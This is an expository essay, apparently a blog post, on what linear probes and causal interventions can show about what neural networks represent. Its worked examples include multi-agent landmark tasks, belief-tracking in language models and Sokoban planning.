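Researchers who study neural networks also use the term "mediator", but in a much less demanding sense. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a mediator as any intermediate node on a causal path from an input to an output. In a network, this can be a single unit, a whole layer or a direction in activity space.

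A causal mediator doesn't have to stand for anything. In an example from *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a sailor's food affects his risk of scurvy through his intake of vitamin C. A doctor might infer something about the sailor's diet from that intake, but the sailor's body doesn't use it as information about his diet. The input doesn't have to come from an environment either. If someone fed 14 random numbers to a landmark agent, its hidden units would still mediate between those numbers and its actions, even though there would be no partners for the units to carry information about.

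If a system uses the information in a state, changing the state in the right way should change what the system does, so a mediating state is also a causal mediator. But not every causal mediator is a mediating state. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model whose refusal of a request might depend on a concept of toxicity, or on something superficial that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Altering either could change the model's answer, so either would be a causal mediator. Similarly, altering a unit that tracks a landmark agent's own velocity might send the agent to a different landmark, but this wouldn't show that the agent uses any information about its partners.

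### No theory of content

If further experiments showed that the landmark agents use the decoded state to cover the landmarks, it would be a mediating state, but Markman and Dietrich would not conclude that it means "my partner is heading for landmark 1". They say that they offer no theory of content, and that a mediating state can mean something other than what it carries information about. They compare themselves to Gregor Mendel, who worked out what genes do without knowing the DNA sequences that make them up.

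The four conditions don't settle what a state is about, as Markman and Dietrich's own thermostat example shows. Holding a match under the thermostat can make it behave as though the room were hot when the room is below freezing. Markman and Dietrich count this as an error, but it is one only if the strip's curvature is about the room rather than the air next to the strip. All four conditions hold on either reading. In another article from 2000, *Extending the classical view of representation*, Markman and Dietrich suggest that meaning depends partly on correspondence with things outside and partly on a state's relations to other states. They don't say how to combine the two to decide a particular case.

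## What a successful probe shows about information

Markman and Dietrich require information to flow from the environment into the system, and a successful probe is the usual evidence that it does. For the landmark agents, this is clear without a probe. Each agent receives its partners' positions, which are evidence of where the partners will end up, and its hidden layers have no other source of information about the partners. A probe can also show the form in which the hidden layers hold this information, but the result depends heavily on the choice of probe and baseline.

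### Processing cannot add information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a partner is equally likely to end at each of three landmarks, the uncertainty *H*(*Y*) about its destination *Y* is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the destination and the agent's observation *X* is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

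According to the data-processing inequality, no processing of *X* can increase this amount. In the landmark agent, the hidden activity *h*(*X*) depends only on *X*, so someone who already has *X* learns nothing more from *h*(*X*). The two together therefore contain *I*(*Y*;*X*) bits about the destination. But the two together also contain whatever *h*(*X*) provides on its own, plus whatever *X* adds to it, and the addition can't be negative. It follows that

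$$I(Y;h(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

The same reasoning applies to the second hidden layer in relation to the first. For agents with a memory, such as the kitchen agents, *X* stands for everything the agent has observed so far.

The inequality limits how accurately any probe could decode the goals of the Sheldon agents, which head for a fixed landmark. If a researcher assigns those landmarks at random, without regard to where the agents start, the observation at the first step contains no information about a Sheldon agent's goal. The hidden activity therefore contains none either, and no probe could do better than chance on new episodes. As the episode continues, the agent's position provides more information about its goal.

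The two sides of the inequality are equal if one can reconstruct the observation from the hidden activity. This is probably possible for the first hidden layer, which computes 128 weighted sums of only 14 numbers. Even if half the units are at zero, the other 64 would normally be enough to solve for all 14 numbers. If so, the observation and the first layer contain the same amount of information about a partner's destination, even though Matiisen and colleagues decoded the destination much better from the first layer.

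In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. Two different sentences practically never produce the same numbers, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. BERT's numbers therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that if probing is meant to measure mutual information, searching for grammar in BERT's numbers is "nonsensical", because we know the answer in advance.

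An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows how far real probes are from measuring mutual information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText, since one can recover the word from BERT's numbers. Yet the probes extracted more information from BERT than from fastText in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained after the probe had used BERT's numbers, compared with 0.23 bits for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. Their probes were networks with several layers, and for each estimate they trained 50 and kept the best. A linear probe is likely to miss even more of the information.

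### Information that a particular kind of probe can use

One response is to include the probe's limits in the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, starts with the example of encrypted messages. By the standard measure, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who intercepts them without the key can't do much with it.

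To define usable information, one first chooses a family of probes, *V*, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains after reading a state *R* is then

$$H_V(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](y)\right]$$

Here *f*[*r*](*y*) is the probability that probe *f* assigns to the correct label *y* after reading the state *r*. The expression is the average penalty for the best probe in the family, where a probe pays more the less probability it gave to the right answer. The usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with the best probe that doesn't read the state at all:

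$$I_V(R\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid R)$$

If the family *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a narrower family, processing can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

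The definition also explains why an unlimited probe is useless for studying a network. Such a probe could compute the hidden layer from the landmark agent's raw observation, then do whatever the best probe of that layer does. Probing the observation would therefore always work at least as well as probing any hidden layer, for any property and any network, trained or not. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with an unlimited probe, even a code assigning each sentence its own arbitrary number would score as well as BERT. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) reports that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. An unlimited probe's success shows something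 about the task, namely that the property can be predicted from the input.

So the probe needs limits, but it's not obvious which ones. Linear probes make sense for the landmark agents. Each unit in the second hidden layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the first layer's activity, so one with the right weights could pick up whatever a linear probe can read from the first layer. But Ivanova and colleagues warn that a linear probe is only a stand-in for what the rest of the network can extract, since most steps between layers are nonlinear. A network may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. A linear probe's success also doesn't show that any second-layer unit actually has the weights needed to pick up what the probe reads.

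### The case against the decoder's dictum

The idea that a linear probe can stand in for the rest of the system is also what supports the decoder's dictum. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows:

1. Decoding reveals information that is present in neural activity.
2. If a group of neurons encodes something, it must be possible to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to that function.
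4. Linear classifiers are sufficiently similar to the brain's own way of reading its signals.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something from neural activity, that is good evidence that the activity represents it.

They accept the first premise and don't dispute the second, that encoded information is decodable, which doesn't imply the converse. They also grant that information at least partly determines what a representation is about. They dispute the fourth premise, which is supposed to ensure that the brain could use the information the classifier finds.

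Neuroscientists distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier will use any difference between the experimental conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, and its training does not confine it to the differences that the brain uses. It may combine signals in the same way as a neuron and still rely on different information.

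Linear classifiers can predict the orientation of the lines a person is looking at from scans of their primary visual cortex (V1). V1 does encode orientation, but in columns of cells too narrow for the scanner to resolve, so it is unclear why the decoding works. One explanation is that each block of tissue in the scan happens to contain slightly more cells for some orientations than for others. Other explanations are a bias in how V1 maps the visual field and activity caused by the edges of the image. So although V1 represents the property that the classifier predicts, we don't know that the classifier uses that representation.

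Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to which brain area is specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from brain scans in 2009, their classifier was right 86% of the time for V1 and 65% for V5/MT+. A later study found a response bias in V1 and its neighbouring areas, but not in V5/MT+, that seems to explain the difference.

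Part of this evidence depends on the coarseness of brain scans, so it doesn't carry over to artificial networks, where researchers can read every unit exactly. The fourth premise is also more plausible for the landmark agents than for brains, since we know that their second-layer units compute weighted sums. But the point about greed still applies. The researcher fits the first-layer probe's 387 adjustable numbers to labels for the partner's destination. The second layer's weights come from training on the reward, so they need not pick out the same information.

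A probe can also succeed when it assumes a code quite different from the one it is applied to. In *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) ran a simulation in which the numbers from 0 to 99,999 stood for stimuli and the 17 binary digits of each number stood for brain activity. They trained a linear model to predict the binary digits from the five decimal digits, then tested it on 10,000 new numbers by comparing each prediction with the actual binary codes of all 10,000. On average, the correct code was closer to the prediction than about 70% of the codes were, compared with 50% for guessing.

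The probe succeeds because the two codes are systematically related, not because they share a format, since binary codes contain no decimal digits. For example, the first of the 17 binary digits is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, and the leading decimal digit nearly determines whether a number is that large. The last binary digit depends on whether the number is odd, which a weighted sum of decimal digits hardly predicts. A researcher who saw only the above-chance result might conclude that the simulated brain stored numbers in decimal.

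Ritchie and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that no working scientist believes the dictum. They answer with examples from leading researchers, including a definition of decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

The second reply would restrict the dictum to the areas where decoding works best, but in the motion experiment that would favour V1. It would also make poor decoding count as evidence that an area does not represent something. In macaques, single-cell recordings show that certain areas strongly encode which face the animal is looking at, but classifiers could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

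The third reply, which Ritchie and colleagues take more seriously, is to connect decoding with behaviour. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart while in a scanner. The shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital complex. The later area was the only one where decoding worked when people answered correctly but failed when they made mistakes, which suggests that it contributed to their answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept such links as valuable evidence but argue that they are not sufficient, because a brain area may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without the brain using that information itself.

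Ritchie and colleagues propose instead using the structure of the activity to predict details of behaviour through a psychological model. For instance, researchers can ask people how similar various objects are and check whether objects they judge to be similar also produce similar activity. Researchers can also measure how far each activity pattern lies from the classifier's boundary between two categories. If the brain decides in a similar way, patterns far from the boundary should lead to faster responses, and Carlson and Ritchie found this in two studies. Ritchie and colleagues present these results as a way forward but don't claim that the results establish what the brain represents.

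One could test the landmark agents similarly by checking whether an agent turns towards a free landmark sooner when the probe strongly predicts that its partner is heading for a different one. That would be better evidence than accuracy alone, but it would still be a correlation. When the partner is very close to a landmark, both the probe's prediction and the agent's choice might be clearer, even if the agent doesn't use the state that the probe reads. One has to change the state itself to rule that out.

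### Decoding a destination without tracking a goal

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who decodes from brain scans whether people are looking at living or non-living things. After she dies, a colleague finds the scans and pictures but not the labels. The colleague notices that the pictures show either small or large things and trains a new classifier on size. It works just as well, because all the living things in the pictures happened to be small. The same activity patterns now seem to represent size.

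In the landmark task, the landmark nearest to a partner could play the same role as size. Suppose, for illustration, that at a certain step a partner is equally likely to be nearest to any of the three landmarks, and that it ends at the nearest one in 65% of episodes. Suppose also that a linear probe can read the nearest landmark from the agent's hidden activity, which contains nothing else about the partner. A probe trained to predict the final landmark will learn to predict the nearest one and be right 65% of the time, which is within the 50 to 70% that Matiisen and colleagues reported. If the other 35% of episodes divide evenly between the two remaining landmarks, the hidden activity carries about 0.3 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the destination. It therefore carries information about the partner's destination, as the first of the four claims requires, even though it tracks only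 where the partner is now.

Such a state could also explain why the probe did better on the first hidden layer than on the raw observation. Let *p* be the partner's position relative to the agent, and *l*ᵢ the relative position of landmark *i*. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert p-l_i\rVert^2=\lVert p\rVert^2-2\,p\cdot l_i+\lVert l_i\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every landmark, so the comparison depends on the other two. Both require multiplying coordinates by coordinates, whereas a linear probe can only multiply each coordinate by a fixed weight and add up the results. This can make the probe fail badly. If coordinates are measured from the centre of the arena and the whole arrangement is rotated half a turn about that point, all 14 numbers change sign. The same landmark is still nearest to the partner, but every weighted sum changes sign too. If the sum for landmark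 1 was higher than the sum for landmark 2 before the rotation, it is now lower, and only the probe's constants could prevent the mistake.

The first hidden layer removes this obstacle even without training. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If one unit's sum is *z* and another's is −*z*, their outputs add up to the absolute value of *z*, which stays the same when the arrangement rotates. With 128 units, even random weights give a probe many functions of this general kind to combine. The probe also has 387 adjustable numbers when it reads the hidden layer, compared with 45 when it reads the observation.

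Matiisen and colleagues infer from the difference in accuracy that the agents learned a transformation that makes destinations more explicit. To show that the transformation was learned, they would have to show that a probe is more accurate on the trained layer than on an untrained layer of the same size. They compare the hidden layers with the observation, the actions and random noise, but not with an untrained layer. That comparison can matter. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, reports that a probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on a random representation as on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model.

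The other missing control is the nearest-landmark rule itself, which predicts at each step that the partner will end at the landmark it is closest to. Like the probe's accuracy, the rule's accuracy should rise during an episode as partners approach their landmarks. At the last step, it should be close to 100%, since a partner covering a landmark is nearly always closer to it than to the others. The probe's accuracy was lower than that, so a simple rule about positions would have been more accurate at the last step. It is unknown whether the rule would also have been more accurate at earlier steps, which are the ones that matter for a claim about anticipating goals.

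### Baselines and control tasks

Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents to even out their landmark preferences, so always guessing the same landmark no longer works well. But the chance level of one in three follows from the probe having three labels and doesn't account for everything else a hidden state might track. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* similarly argues that researchers never have a full list of what a brain area represents, so they can't know the true baseline. In practice, researchers can only compare the probe with the best simple explanations available, such as the nearest landmark or the agent's own destination.

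Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's can be misleading. Suppose a hidden state identified a partner's destination only in the episodes where the partner does not go to its nearest landmark. On its own, the state would do worse than the nearest-landmark rule, although it would contain exactly the information that the rule lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose giving the baseline *B* to both probes and measuring the difference

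$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros in the second term stand in for the missing hidden state. They call this conditional probing. When they applied it to ELMo, the ordinary method gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, over and above the information in the words alone. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers was therefore in information that the words alone already provided.

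For the landmark agents, *B* could be three numbers that mark the landmark nearest to the partner. A positive difference would show that a linear probe can extract information about the destination from the hidden layer that *B* does not provide. For example, the layer's activity might reflect that another agent is even closer to that landmark and will get there first. If *B* were instead an untrained layer's activity, the difference would measure what training had added.

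Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang assigned a random label to every word in the vocabulary, so that "walk" might always count as a noun and "tree" always as an adverb. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method for part-of-speech tagging.

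However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. If accuracy on the control task depended only on the probe, it should be the same for any representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing a trained language model with a random one, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task rewards only memorisation, and that memorising is a normal part of knowing a language. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe that helps predict them. The total is low when a simple probe can quickly learn the labels from a layer. This method treats the probe's complexity as a matter of degree, but the total still measures how easy the labels are to extract, regardless of what the state tracks.

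The landmark task has no vocabulary, so it needs a different kind of control task. One could divide the arena into squares, assign each square a landmark at random, and train the probe to name the landmark assigned to the partner's square. Giving each episode a random label wouldn't work, because no probe could predict the labels of new episodes. If the probe named the assigned landmarks nearly as well as it predicts destinations, that would suggest it can read almost any function of the partner's position from the layer, and decoding the destination would be much less remarkable.

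### Changing the input

A probe can pass a control task and still depend on the wrong thing, as happened in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. The probes predicted how much of a robot's task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, using the activity of the network that controlled the robot. Even powerful probes did much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, so memorisation did not explain the result. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 95% of the variation in the real labels.

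One test of strong decodability changed the instruction but not the scene, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". A robot that has nearly finished with the pear has made little or no progress with the apple, so the probe's predictions should have changed. They hardly did, probably because the probe had been using only the images. A probe will tend to fail this test if it relies on something that was merely correlated with the property in the original data.

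The researchers then trained a second probe, on a later layer, with examples of changed instructions labelled as no progress. It responded to new instructions as they wanted, but now accounted for only 33% of the variation under the original ones. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable, but by their own definition a probe should work on the changed inputs without retraining, and this one was trained on the same kind of change. Its success shows that the later layer contains information about whether the instruction fits what the robot is doing. The result is weaker evidence that the layer contains information about progress, especially because the "no progress" labels were an approximation.

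Nobody seems to have tested the landmark agents for strong decodability, but the test would be simple. A researcher could take an episode in which partner A starts nearest to landmark 1 and ends there, rerun it with partner B already on landmark 1, and keep only the cases in which A now goes to landmark 2. A's starting position and nearest landmark are unchanged, so a probe that reads only the nearest landmark will still predict landmark 1. If the original probe, without retraining, predicts landmark 2 from the first step, then the hidden layer carries information about A's destination that goes beyond A's own position, though the probe may be detecting only B's presence on landmark 1.

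## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Even if the probe passed that test, the information it decodes could have no effect on the agent's behavior, as two invented networks show.

### A copied goal and an exclusive-or

In the first network, the partner has two possible goals, coded 0 and 1. One hidden unit copies this number. A probe that reads the unit predicts the partner's goal perfectly and would pass every control in the previous section. But the unit has no outgoing connections, so changing its value would not change how the network acts.

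Trained networks rarely contain a unit with no connections, but they can contain directions in activity space that likewise have no effect on the output. In the landmark agents, five weighted sums of the 128 units in the second hidden layer determine the action. At least 123 independent directions in that layer therefore have no effect on the action, and a probe can read any of them.

The second network takes as input the partner's goal and an independent random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its action is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

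| Partner's goal | Random bit | Action | Action if someone flips the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The action is 1 half the time whichever goal the partner has, so a probe given only the action can't do better than chance. But flipping the goal always flips the action. A network's output can therefore depend on a property in every case even when a probe can't decode the property from that output.

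The near-chance accuracy that Matiisen and colleagues got from the agents' actions may have a similar cause. The positions of the landmarks and the agent act much like the random bit for a probe that receives only the agent's acceleration. The low accuracy is therefore consistent with agents either using their partners' destinations or ignoring them.

### Removal, steering and interchange

Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing the state, letting the rest of the network run and observing the effect. Suppose a probe finds a direction *d* of length 1 in the hidden activity *h*. The coordinate *d*·*h* is about 3 when the partner heads for landmark 1 and about −2 when it heads for landmark 2.

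Removal, also called ablation, deletes the coordinate:

$$h'=h-(d\cdot h)\,d$$

The coordinate is now 0, whatever the partner is doing. If the agent then coordinates worse, it may have needed the information. But the agent has hardly ever encountered a value of 0 along this direction, and it might perform worse for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the coordinate to its average instead.

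Steering instead adds a multiple of *d*. Adding −5*d* turns a coordinate of 3 into −2, and the agent should then behave as though its partner were heading for landmark 2. Interchange, or activation patching, takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the network on an original input *o* and a counterfactual input *c*, and copies the coordinate from the second run into the first:

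$$h'=h_o+(d\cdot h_c-d\cdot h_o)\,d$$

One can also interchange a whole layer, or everything a network holds about one word.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's influence on the output passes through a particular state. Let *H*(*x*) be the value the state takes for input *x*, and let *Y*(*x*, *h*) be the output when the input is *x* and a researcher holds the state at *h*. The average indirect effect of changing the input from *o* to *c* is

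$$\mathrm{IE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(o,H(c))-Y(o,H(o))\,\big]$$

The rest of the network still receives *o*, so any change in the output must come through the state. In the network with the copied goal, the indirect effect through the copying unit is zero in every case. In the exclusive-or network, flipping the goal changes the action every time, but the average effect is also zero because the action rises from 0 to 1 in half the cases and falls from 1 to 0 in the other half. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by predicting how the output should change in each pair of runs and counting how often the prediction is correct.

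Researchers also have to limit how much of the network they interchange. Because everything a landmark agent receives passes through its first hidden layer, replacing all of that layer's activity with its activity from another episode would make the agent act exactly as it did in that episode. This would happen even if the agent ignored its partners, so an informative interchange has to be confined to the part of the layer that the probe reads.

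### Steering what characters believe

Researchers have taken such interventions furthest in language models that answer questions about what story characters believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like this one: a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

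The probes read the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. In Mistral-7B, a small language model, probes on many heads detected whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they were more than 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads from which they could decode best while the model answered questions about the character's beliefs. One steering direction came from the probe for the character's belief alone. Another came from a probe with four labels and pointed towards cases where the character believes a false statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of stories for which the model got both versions right.

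| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Character believes it | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Character believes it, but it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction that best predicted the character's belief changed the models' answers little more than a random direction did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models' much stronger signal about what is true may have masked its effect. The combined direction changed the answers substantially, so something in those heads can affect them.

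It is less clear whether the push improved the models' reasoning about beliefs. In DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose on false beliefs but fell on true ones, and the share of stories answered correctly in both versions barely changed. We would expect this if the push simply made the model favour whichever answer contradicts the facts. In Mistral, that share nearly doubled, which such a bias is less likely to explain. The direction also transferred to some extent to questions about what the character would do next. When Zhu and colleagues used it on these questions in Mistral, accuracy in the false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction.

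A year later, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* applied the method to models that take in video as well as text. The researchers made 1,296 short videos of two agents moving between three rooms in a grid, each with a written description. An agent can't see past a closed door, so it can miss an object being moved. The researchers steered the attention heads whose probes were most accurate and report that the models' answers improved. But they labelled an example as true only if it had both the right perspective and the right belief. A direction that separates true from false examples might therefore track either, and the improvement after steering doesn't show which one it tracks.

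Steering experiments also don't show whether the model's answers depend on the state when nobody steers it. Zhu and colleagues searched for the number of attention heads and the steering strength that worked best. Steering at that strength shows that the answers can depend on the state, but the state may normally vary too little to affect them.

### How a model answers a question about a belief

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on interchange and tried to work out every step between a story and the model's answer. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what a character believes is in a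 container that someone else filled unseen. They ran the main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated them on a model with 405 billion weights and another with 14 billion. Each test used 80 cases drawn from stories that the model answered correctly.

Their method is causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and matches each of its variables *v* to an internal state *h*. Next comes the same interchange in both. If the match is right, then

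$$N_{h\leftarrow h(c)}(o)=A_{v\leftarrow v(c)}(o)$$

The left side is the network's output on *o* after it receives the state *h* from *c*. The right side is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to *v*. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of cases in which the two sides agree.

In the algorithm Prakash and colleagues proposed, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type. Where the story mentions a drink, the model stores that drink's label with the labels of the character and container that go with it. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, which are the second character and the second container, the model looks for the drink label stored with their labels. It finds "second drink", then looks up which drink that is. The researchers call each of these steps a lookback, because the model goes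 back to an earlier word for information it didn't carry forward.

### An answer that matches neither story

The algorithm leads to an odd prediction about the final colon in the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The story above is the original, and its answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual story, Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time.

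When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state at the colon evidently contained the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both versions. The algorithm predicts "beer" because the copied state contains the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the copied state had contained the drink itself, the answer would have been "tea", and if it had contained nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

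The model consistently answered "beer" when the researchers patched those layers and switched to "tea" when they patched later ones. Disruption from the patching wouldn't explain this pattern, though it might sometimes have produced "beer", since that is the only other drink in the original story.

The earlier steps produced equally specific results. The labels for characters and containers were present at the words naming them in layers 20 to 34. Interchanging these labels had little effect by itself, as the algorithm predicts, because the change reaches both the labels stored with the drink and those copied to the question, so the two still match. When the researchers held the stored labels fixed and changed only those copied to the question, the model named the other drink. A researcher who tried only the first intervention might have concluded that the model doesn't use these labels.

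Other stories include a sentence saying that one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink by patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23, or by patching the question and the answer position after layer 31. In the layers between, only the two patches together worked. The researchers interpret this as another lookback, with a matching label in each place. Because the stories had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what the lookback retrieves, but the evidence is consistent with a label for the character being watched.

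The other two models showed the same pattern, and preliminary tests on the kind of stories Zhu and colleagues used gave similar results in similar layers. But the directions that held the labels were different for those stories, so a probe trained on one set of stories might fail on the other even though the model solves both in the same way. The prompts also spelled out the rules for what a character can believe, so the results don't show how the models would handle a question without those rules.

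### What this means for a stored belief

In these stories, the model seems to combine separate labels into an answer about what Carla believes only when someone asks, rather than storing the belief "Carla thinks the cup contains coffee" and reading it out on request. Before the question, the word "coffee" carries labels that link it to the second character and the second container. After the question, the colon carries a label meaning "second drink" for about 20 layers.

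The label at the colon stands for a position in a list, and the same label would serve for wine, milk or anything else that came second, though one could still call the stored labels a belief record because they are enough to determine the answer. If coffee always comes second in the stories, a probe trained to predict "coffee" from the colon in the middle layers might well succeed, although the model is using only the order. Successfully decoding a belief therefore doesn't show that any single state holds it, even in a model that uses the decoded state to answer correctly.

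The same may be true of the landmark agents. They might store the position of each agent and landmark, and combine these positions only when choosing a direction. A probe could then predict a partner's destination from the stored positions, even though the agent never computes that destination.

### Editing an agent's own plan

A landmark agent has to move over many steps, whereas language models only have to name a drink. The closest precedent for an experiment on a landmark agent is Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. For every square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a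 box off it.

The researchers designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. At every time step, they added the direction that the probe associated with "never" to each square on the short route. They also added the direction that the probe associated with the first step of the long route to the square where that route began, until the agent had passed that square. The edits succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels for each kind of route.

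| Edited plan and vector added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, vectors from the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of the same length as the probe's still worked nearly a third of the time in most conditions, though the rate varied widely between sets. This makes the probe's 56% success rate less impressive. The results for the agent's own route are very strong, however. Adding the right vectors nearly always made the agent complete a different plan, which disruption alone would be unlikely to do.

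Repeating the edit may have mattered because new observations could otherwise overwrite it, which the blogger suspected had happened in the two-agent grid. Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's own plan, which should directly affect its next move. Information about a partner affects the agent's choice only in some situations, so an experimenter has to find those first.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested removing a direction while two agents kept interacting. Pairs of language-model agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Before each round, they exchanged non-binding messages. To find the direction, the researchers took the difference between a model's average activity over messages about mutual benefit and its average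 activity over messages that put the sender first. They removed that direction whenever an agent chose an action, and compared each game with an unaltered one.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, agents normally switched between the two actions in 6% of rounds. Removing the direction at layer 22 raised this to 70%. The agents were still confident in each choice, so the removal hadn't simply made them act at random. Removing the corresponding direction at layer 18 or earlier had no clear effect.

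This shows how large an effect can become when each altered action feeds into later rounds, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction stands for. The researchers didn't remove random directions for comparison, although they did use them when testing steering. The two kinds of message also recommend different actions, so the direction might stand for an action rather than a message's content. Finally, the direction came from a difference between averages, not from a probe trained to predict the partner's goal.

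### The test for the landmark agents

A researcher could combine these methods to test the landmark agents. The probe's prediction depends only on the differences between the scores it gives the three landmarks. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights behind those scores, everything it reads lies in the plane spanned by *w*₁ − *w*₂ and *w*₁ − *w*₃. If *P* is the projection onto that plane, the researcher can interchange just that part of the first hidden layer:

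$$h'=h_o+P(h_c-h_o)$$

The probe then makes exactly the same prediction for the original episode as it made for the counterfactual one, while the layer's other 126 dimensions are unchanged.

The test needs moments when the partner's destination should affect our agent's choice. Suppose the third agent is already covering landmark 3, partner A is heading for landmark 1, and our agent is about midway between landmarks 1 and 2. Without intervention, our agent goes to landmark 2. The researcher then replaces the plane's coordinates with those from an episode in which A was heading for landmark 2. If our agent uses this information to choose a free landmark, it should go to landmark 1.

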